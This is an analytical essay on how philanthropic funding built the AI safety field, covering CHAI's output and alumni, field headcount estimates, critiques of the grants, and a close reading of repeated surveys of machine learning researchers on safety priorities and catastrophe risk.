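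One of these papers, *Inverse Reward Design*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017. It treats the objective that designers write down as evidence of what they want, which is reliable mainly in the situations they had in mind. For example, if they have scored a delivery robot only on roads and grass, the robot should be uncertain how they would score a frozen pond, and go round it. Another paper, *LESS is More*, on modelling human behaviour, won the prize for best technical paper at a leading conference on human-robot interaction in 2020. Russell believed that the centre's papers had helped make AI safety respectable. He was not a neutral judge, but the reviewers and prize committees who accepted this work were mostly outsiders.

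Between July 2020 and December 2021 the centre's researchers published 54 papers, as Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, recorded. He also counted six students who had finished their doctorates, although one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc. They went to a mixture of places:

| Person | Next position |
|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Karthika Mohan | Assistant professor, Oregon State University |
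| Rohin Shah | Research scientist, DeepMind |
| Vael Gates | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
| Thanard Kurutach | Research scientist, Cruise (driverless cars) |

Jaime Fernández Fisac, an earlier graduate, became an assistant professor at Princeton in July 2021. CHAI (2021) also congratulated Cody Wild, a research engineer, on moving to Google Research.

Within about five years, three of the centre's former members had become professors who could supervise students. This is the best evidence that the plan worked as its funders intended. But not everyone at the centre was working on the control of advanced AI. One paper Russell listed described a better way to train a program to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Outsiders who tried to count the centre's safety researchers in 2022 could only put the number between 5 and 50.

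### New groups and a rough headcount

More groups appeared around 2021 and 2022. Samuel Bowman, a language technology researcher at New York University, started an alignment group that had about eight members. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, became director of the Center for AI Safety, a new non-profit with about ten researchers. Adam Gleave, who had been a doctoral student at CHAI, founded FAR AI, another non-profit of similar size.

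By then Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger, all organisers of the 2017 alignment workshop, had their own groups at Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge, with about 20 researchers in total. All three had cared about AI safety since they were students, so their groups are evidence that the field was training its own supervisors. Bowman's group is better evidence of persuasion, since he was already known for his work in another area.

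In December 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, which is AI safety in the narrow sense. The 90 per cent interval was 200 to 1,000. *New 80,000 Hours estimate* (2022) combines three methods and counts two half-time researchers as one person. The ranges below are also 90 per cent intervals.

| Starting point | Technical research | Governance and strategy |
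|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| A count by Stephen McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

The final figure is a geometric mean. For three numbers, this is the cube root of their product, which for technical research is

∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

The same calculation for governance gives about 107, so the total is about 420, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 400. An ordinary average would have given nearly 460, because Leech's high figure would have counted for more. That figure is high partly because it allows for relevant work by academic computer scientists who tend to be missing from lists of safety organisations.

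The work took about two days. AI Watch may have missed some organisations, counted some people twice and included others who had left the field. Until that month, 80,000 Hours had given a figure of 300, based on a few hours' work. It warned readers that the increase came from a better estimate, not from new recruits. McAleese's own total for 2022 was also about 400. An update of that count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), puts the total at about 1,100 people, about 600 of them in technical work.

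Someone who replied to the 80,000 Hours estimate complained that it left out the many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of the people it counted. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure useful research. For judging the campaign, the more serious problem is that a headcount does not separate machine learning researchers who changed their minds from people who learned machine learning because they were already worried.

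### Did the money only relabel research?

A professor who already works on detecting unusual inputs can describe the work as AI safety, take the grant and carry on as before. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff illustrate the general problem with the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, they would probably have found her results without her, so her grant has achieved much less than her publications suggest.

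GiveWell conceded in 2015 that some of the winning projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but said this was far from clear for most of them. It also wanted the competition as a whole to succeed, because talented applicants might give up on AI safety if their first proposals failed.

That reply makes sense for a funder trying to build a field, but it also makes the grants very hard to judge, because a project that changed nothing can still count as encouragement. Dewey's long conversations with professors were a better safeguard, since they gave Open Philanthropy a chance to redirect the work. The objection is weakest against the Berkeley centre, because Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money.

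Fashion can draw academics into a field, as grants do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why academics took up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a network: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were joking about a later boom, but professors in 2016 had the same incentives.

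### A few donors and a shared culture

Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main funder, and Campos and Schiff put its grants at $330 million by 2023. Relying on so few donors risks a sudden loss of funding. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to groups concerned about AI risk, but it closed that same year when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

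Another risk is that researchers learn to agree with the people who pay them. Funders and grantees often knew each other well. GiveWell disclosed that one applicant in 2015 was a friend of several of its staff and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that the head of MIRI, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

Ahmed and her co-authors examined this culture in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these activities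 fit together, they imagined a computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the community's forums in the evenings.

The study describes a culture, and people who share a culture can still be right about AI. But it raises a problem with treating the field's growth as evidence of persuasion. The imagined student had never worked in mainstream machine learning before worrying about AI, so had no sceptical opinion to give up. Funding such students can enlarge the field without changing established researchers' minds.

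Transformer also describes a close-knit circle of donors and friends in which groupthink can be mistaken for truth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so at least in this case the funding did not prevent criticism.

The funders saw some of these dangers. Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", and said it would not have joined the 2015 competition if its own non-technical staff had been choosing the winners. As for relying on one donor, Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give the Berkeley centre substantial funding soon. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and the decision was months away.

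These answers are reasonable for 2016 and explain why the field started with so few donors. But an expert panel offers limited protection when the experts come from the same circle.

### Did safety money speed AI up?

The most disputed grant was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Critics who feared rapid progress in AI argued that the grant had helped a company that later did more than almost any other to speed it up. Campos and Schiff call such effects "capabilities externalities". They also report the reply, citing Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, while the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in how seriously the company took safety.

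The reply is plausible, given how much OpenAI later raised. But it uses the same reasoning as the relabelling objection. If a recipient would have found the money anyway, a grant's money does neither harm nor good, so the case for the OpenAI grant rests on influence that outsiders cannot measure.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 Dewey praised OpenAI and DeepMind's joint work on training with human ratings as the kind of alignment work he hoped to see more of, though Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Companies later used the method to turn language models into popular products, including ChatGPT.

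Dewey doubted that safety and capability were two separate technologies in a race, because much safety research needs fairly capable systems to study. Dewey also thought a philanthropist had no good way to slow AI down, given how much money and pressure were pushing the other way. These arguments are a good defence of grants to professors and students, whose budgets were tiny compared with those of the companies, but a weaker defence of giving $30 million to one of the companies.

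## Repeated surveys of conference authors

Grants and headcounts show little about the thousands of machine learning researchers who never applied for safety money or joined a safety group. Between 2016 and 2023, two overlapping teams surveyed authors at the field's leading conferences four times. Many more of these authors wanted extra safety research in 2022 than in 2016, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still 5 per cent.

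### The poll of 2012–13

The closest thing to a measurement from before the campaign is a poll from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups how advanced AI would affect humanity in the long run. Each person divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns give the average probabilities.

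| Group | Replies | Extremely bad | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw about a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome. But about two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted, and these people were much more worried than the other two groups. The letter to the most-cited authors also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28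 people who had not replied, and got three more answers.

The poll also set a lower bar for advanced AI than later surveys did. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median respondent saw an even chance of this by 2040. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives 2057 as conference authors' answer to the most similar question. The later date is more likely due to a stricter definition than to researchers growing more doubtful as deep learning succeeded. The 2016 team had tightened the definition partly because they feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

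The most-cited authors are probably the best match of the four groups for the later samples, although they were older and more senior. On average, they gave an extremely bad outcome an 8 per cent chance, close to the 9 per cent that conference authors gave in 2016. The comparison shows no sign that fear of catastrophe rose in the campaign's first three years, but 29 people are too few to rule out a sizeable change.

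### Four surveys from 2016 to 2023

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. They paid respondents, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation. Each person received a random selection of the questions. HLMI now meant that unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

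The replies arrived in May and June 2016, more than a year after the open letter and almost two years after *Superintelligence*. The 2016 figures therefore already include any effect of the early campaign, and comparing them with later figures can show only what changed afterwards.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the next survey in September and October 2019 and changed many of the questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used the 2016 questions again, with few changes. It closed on 3 August 2022, about four months before the release of ChatGPT. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in October 2023 with a much larger sample and a $50 reward.

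| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors from 2015 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2018, and people who had answered in 2016 | 524 of 3,030 | 17% |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors from 2022 at six leading venues | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% |

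Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were the same as in 2016 and 2022. Surveying authors from more venues seems to have made little difference, since NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample where Grace and colleagues checked.

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 and says in its *FAQ* that the results will be out soon. Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that they should be out soon, replying to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

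Open Philanthropy, the campaign's main funder, also helped pay for the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys, which provide much of the best evidence about the campaign's effects. However, the AI Impacts team published the wording of its questions, so others can judge the answers.

### Support for more safety research

In 2016 and 2022, respondents read a definition of AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. The examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on how the public could benefit from AI. Respondents then said how much society should prioritize this research compared with how much it did at the time. The figures below are from AI Impacts.

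| Priority compared with today | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

Support for a higher priority rose from 49 per cent to 69 per cent by 2022, and was 70 per cent in 2023. The 2022 rows add up to 68 because of rounding.

The rise of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 100 people had answered the question in each year, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points.

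The share of respondents who wanted less safety research hardly changed, going from 13 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2022. The share content with the current level shrank, and the share choosing "much more" grew by almost the same amount. The campaign may have won over many people who had no strong view, but there is little sign that opposition to it fell.

The question also asked respondents to compare the amount of safety research they wanted with the current amount, which was growing. By one broad count, the annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. A researcher who wanted a fixed amount of safety research would have become less likely to ask for more as the field grew. The rise in support therefore suggests that the amount researchers wanted grew faster than the amount being done, unless they had not noticed the field's growth.

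Published figures for 2016 differ slightly, but by much less than the rise of about 20 points. The results table by Grace and colleagues gives 35 per cent for "more" and 12 per cent for "much more", a total of 47, but their text gives 48. Zhang and colleagues used 47, and AI Impacts later gave 49. Rounding could explain a difference of one point, but not all the changes in AI Impacts' later breakdown, which also reduces "about the same" from 41 to 38 per cent.

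The 2019 result is harder to compare with the others. Zhang and colleagues found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but they had rewritten the definition after consulting safety researchers. They described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone building a more reliable speech recogniser could easily think this covered their work, whereas the 2016 definition would cover it only if its main purpose was to reduce risk.

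Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the new definition might explain the increase. The 2022 survey used the old definition again and still found 69 per cent, so the rise since 2016 was real. But it is unclear whether most of the rise came before or after 2019.

### Reactions to Russell's argument

Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a capable machine with a badly specified objective could do great harm. They rated how important the problem is and how valuable it is to work on it today compared with other problems in AI. The 2016 column comes from Grace and colleagues' results table, and the 2022 column comes from AI Impacts.

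| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Value of work today | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% |
| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 33% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% |
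| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% |

The share of respondents choosing one of the top two answers on importance rose from 39 to 58 per cent. The 2016 table labels the lower of these answers "important" rather than "very important", so the two figures for that answer may not be strictly comparable. But most of the increase was in the top answer, whose share quadrupled.

Many respondents who took the problem seriously did not think work on it was especially valuable. In 2022, 58 per cent rated the problem very important or higher, the top two answers, but only 27 per cent thought work on it was more valuable than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31 per cent of them rated the problem that highly but did not consider work on it more valuable. One reason may be that 57 per cent in 2022 thought the problem was harder than others in AI, up from 33 per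 cent in 2016.

The question about value is the stricter test of the campaign because it compares safety with the other work researchers might do. In 2016, 63 per cent of researchers thought work on Russell's problem less valuable than other work, and 8 per cent thought it more valuable. AI Impacts read this result generously, reporting "broad support" for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments" and noting that a third of researchers thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others.

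By 2022 the ratio of unfavourable to favourable answers had fallen to about three to two, or 40 per cent to 27 per cent. Grace later said on a podcast that the top answer had risen from 8 to 27 per cent, but those figures combine "more valuable" with "much more valuable". "Much more valuable" alone rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent.

Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, 54 per cent of respondents chose one of the top two answers when asked how important Russell's problem was. The share calling it one of the most important problems in the field had fallen from 21 to 13 per cent, even though public attention to the danger had grown over the previous year, when ChatGPT became famous and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI.

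### The estimated chance of catastrophe

The surveys also included a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run outcomes. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
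| 2016 | 5% | 9% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 2047 |

AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey found a median of 2 per cent, but for a slightly different question.

The median of 5 per cent does not show how strongly respondents disagreed. In 2022, a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. If another 3 per cent of respondents had chosen at least 10 per cent, the median would have doubled. A median that stays at 5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that opinion did not change.

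The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome rose by 5 points between 2016 and 2022, mostly because of the pessimists. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, pointed out that the share of respondents who put that probability at 50 per cent or more had grown from 3 to 9 per cent. If six in every hundred respondents had raised their estimate from 5 to 70 per cent, the mean would have risen by 0.06 × 65 = 3.9 points, most of the actual increase, and the median would have stayed the same. The contrast between rising support for safety research and flat estimates of risk therefore holds for the typical researcher, but not at the pessimistic end, where estimates of risk rose too.

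By 2023 the mean was back at 9 per cent, and the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance had fallen to 38 per cent. Answers to a more direct question showed no similar decline. In both 2022 and 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 per cent both times, and the mean went from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent.

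Other respondents estimated the chance of the same disaster happening because people could not control AI. Their median was 10 per cent in both years, double the median for the disaster from any cause, although one cause cannot be likelier than all causes together. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since fewer than 170 people had answered each version. The 2023 survey found the same pattern with 1,321 and 661 answers, so noise is no longer a good explanation. If wording can change the median this much, these figures are too rough to show a modest change in belief.

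Earlier expected dates for HLMI do not explain researchers' growing support for safety work either. The survey teams fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three estimates linking years with probabilities, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Between 2016 and 2022, that year moved only from 2061 to 2060, while support for safety research rose by 20 points. Over the next year, it moved to 2047, and support rose by one point.

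These dates also depend on how the question describes advanced AI. When respondents considered the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the even-chance date was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues could not explain why the dates for two such similar ideas were more than 60 years apart.

Researchers could reasonably want more safety research without raising their estimates of the risk, because a 5 per cent chance of something like extinction was already a strong reason for more work in 2016. The campaign may have persuaded people that safety research was a respectable and practical response to a danger they already thought possible.

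### Changed minds, newcomers or a wider idea of safety

Some respondents may have wanted more "AI safety research" for reasons unrelated to extinction or other catastrophes. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate how important it was for governments and companies to manage each of 13 problems over the next ten years. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. The researchers rated making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" as less important than the American public did. In 2023, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

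In a small experiment in 2023, Grace and colleagues showed some respondents the old definition of safety research and others the same definition with work on biased AI added to the examples. Adding this popular present-day cause did not raise support, and the two groups' answers were almost identical, differing by 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment cannot distinguish whether respondents already counted work on bias as safety research or wanted more safety research either way.

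A wider idea of safety also cannot easily explain the answers about Russell's argument, because respondents read the argument itself, including its claim about self-preservation, and were not just reacting to the word "safety". Across the surveys, they became much more likely to call the problem important and somewhat more willing to see value in working on it. Some may still have been thinking of present-day systems with bad objectives.

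The surveys are much less informative about whether anyone changed their mind, because the conferences had grown so fast. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors. The 2022 team contacted about 4,271, half of the roughly 8,500 it could have reached. Even if every author contacted in 2016 had still been publishing at these conferences in 2021, they would have made up only about a fifth of those 8,500.

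Assume that these veterans and the newcomers were equally likely to reply. Overall support is then

support = ⅕ × veterans' support + ⅘ × newcomers' support

If veterans' support had stayed at 49 per cent, newcomers' support would need to be 74 per cent to give the 69 per cent found in 2022, so the whole rise could have happened without any veteran changing position. If every veteran had instead come to want more safety research, newcomers' support would still have to be about 61 per cent, well above the 2016 figure. On these assumptions, converting veterans could account for at most about 10 points of the 20-point rise, and newcomers must account for the rest.

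The calculation is rough because neither team found an email address for every author. Some of the "newcomers" may have worked in machine learning for years but published elsewhere, so they could have changed their minds too. But many were new, since half the 2023 respondents had spent five years or less in their area of AI. They had started in it around 2018 or later, when AI safety already had workshops, grants and well-known advocates.

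For the campaign, attracting newcomers with favourable views might be as good as persuading older researchers, or better, since newcomers have longer careers ahead. But their views are weaker evidence that the campaign's arguments worked, because a student might have arrived already worried about AI or become worried after seeing what language models could do.

The people entering the field may have differed in other ways that affect the answers. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10 per cent for extinction or a similar disaster, against 5 per cent for those from Europe and North America. The median was 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. This would be consistent with a campaign persuading people who study its arguments, but worried people are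 also more likely to study them.

Asking the same people again would remove the effect of newcomers. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and repeated the questions each person had answered before. Its account of the 2022 survey describes this panel but doesn't include the panel's results. Zhang and colleagues had also contacted people from the 2016 survey again, but their article gives a single figure, 68 per cent, for the whole 2019 sample.

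## Disputes over what the surveys measure

Etzioni had complained that Bostrom's talk in Phoenix contained no data. In September 2016, he published his own data in MIT Technology Review, under a headline stating that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

### A poll about dates

In March the AAAI had sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that the questionnaire contained a single question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

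| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that definition 92.5 per cent of the Fellows agreed with him. The bioethics site BioEdge repeated this interpretation in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, summarising their opinion of the idea as "Not much". One Fellow it quoted expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never".

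In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the campaign's best-known advocates as unconcerned. Bostrom himself thought that experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away, and noted that the same figures could have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

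Others had already paired late forecasts for AI with concern about its risks. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but called for research to begin because the work was expected to take several decades. The blog Slate Star Codex also noted that past research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it very risky.

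Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll provides no information about danger, but for the same reason it does not show that any of the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" were worried. Dafoe and Russell cited Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited AI authors as evidence of worry. More than half of respondents to that poll put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher, but Dafoe and Russell did not mention that only 29 authors had replied. Dafoe also had a stake in such questions, since AI Impacts names him as a collaborator on its 2016 survey.

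Whether to work on the problem now depends partly on how far off AGI is, but also on how long it will take to make it safe. If AGI is 50 years away, researchers have ten years to spare if the safety work will take 40, and 40 years to spare if it will take ten. Etzioni's poll gave a rough estimate of when AGI would arrive, but no estimate of how long the safety work would take.

In a short response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his article as offering "unique data" but did not address the complaint that his question never mentioned risk. His poll had a much higher response rate than any of the later surveys of researchers, but this did not make up for asking the wrong question.

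### What language researchers expected of each other

A researcher may stay quiet about AI risk because they feel sure their colleagues would scoff. A survey can test this belief by asking people for their own views and for guesses about their colleagues' views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2023) did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Samuel Bowman, who had recently turned to alignment research, was on the team.

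The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 were in the target group, having written at least two papers for the main NLP venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5 per cent of the some 6,323 people who met that standard.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
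| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

NLP researchers' average guess of how many colleagues agreed was almost exactly right for the two statements closest to the campaign's concerns. There was therefore no hidden majority of worried researchers who thought few others shared their concern. But the researchers overestimated the share of colleagues who believed in scaling by 30 percentage points.

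Although the average guesses were accurate, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported in a longer version of the paper that a typical guess missed by about 20 points, and that people who called themselves completely confident did slightly worse than the rest. People who have no idea also tend to guess near the middle of the range, so an average of 56 per cent may have been close to the truth partly by chance. This explanation works less well for the nuclear war statement, where the average guess was 37 per cent.

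Agreement with the statement about AGI also did not necessarily show concern, because someone who was simply excited about AGI could agree that the field should understand it. The much starker statement about nuclear war drew many complaints. Some respondents would have agreed with a milder comparison. Others objected that machines do not make decisions, since people choose the data, the design and the use. "Plausible" could also mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. Twenty-three per cent of respondents thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP would do more good than harm in future.

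Michael and colleagues thought the answers were best read as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher who agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe may be reporting a considered view or taking sides in a familiar dispute.

The sample was also skewed. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Fifty-eight per cent lived in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of the main NLP association's members, and only 8 per cent lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26 per cent of members.

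### Does the question suggest the answer?

The median answer of 5 per cent for an outcome like extinction in the AI Impacts surveys made headlines. Tom Dietterich declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funders to pay for one.

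Dietterich had signed the 2015 open letter, won one of the first safety grants and helped run a workshop on reliable machine learning. His refusal meant the survey lost at least one senior researcher who favoured safety work but disliked how the survey framed the risk.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. Van Erven objected that the questions raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how it might happen, and that such talk distracted from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because it meant doing more work for strangers. Mitchell suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

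Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered many such criticisms in an FAQ for AI Impacts. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who found talk of extinction silly had little reason to decline. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end. Even if the missing 5 per cent were the least worried people of all, and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest skipped the question about extinction, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5 per cent, the same as the reported median.

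Grace also pointed out that the median was still 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject, so there were too few committed safety researchers among them to have produced the result.

This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't address the charge that the question itself suggested the idea to respondents, and may even strengthen it. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject has no settled probability to report and has to form one on the spot from whatever the questionnaire provides.

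A simpler answer to part of Dietterich's complaint is that the more direct question about extinction did not tell respondents to assume anything about future machines, and its median answer was the same. Half the respondents had also answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

The format of the answer could still greatly affect the estimates. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public who gave percentages put the chance of human extinction at a median of 5 per cent. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

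Grace replied that nobody had repeated this result, and that a respondent who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the study's organisers guessed that the format would affect experts less, because most already had views on the subject. Another participant pointed out that the effect on experts could be much smaller and still be large. Even if machine learning researchers were 10,000 times less suggestible than the public, their answers would shrink 75-fold, and the 5 per cent would become 0.07 per cent.

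Nobody knows whether that would happen, so the 5 per cent figure should carry little weight as a forecast. Grace calls the forecasts rough and often inconsistent, and concedes that respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction. She defends a more limited use of the figure, because the surveys disproved the common claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction.

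### Asking for the greatest worry

A team at University College London asked for free-text answers instead of probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). From 20 June to 22 July 2024, the team asked people who had recently posted AI papers online, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It then sorted 3,718 answers into categories, allowing up to three categories per answer.

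| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and worry mainly about what people will do with it. They presented the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. They also criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as if their expertise gave them special insight into the future, and for using probabilities that hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

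The team's categories make the campaign's concerns look a little rarer than they were. The team put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", which had 1.6 per cent of answers, and an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under "disempowerment", which had 1.0 per cent. Worries about superintelligent or sentient systems made up another 2.0 per cent. Adding these three categories to existential risk and alignment gives 12 per cent at most, since some answers may appear in more than one category. That is still a small share, though it would be slightly more than malicious use, the largest single category.

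This result is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, because the same people could honestly give both answers. If 100 researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and all thought it nearly certain that people would use AI to spread lies, their median estimate for catastrophe would be 5 per cent, but they would all name misinformation rather than extinction as their greatest worry.

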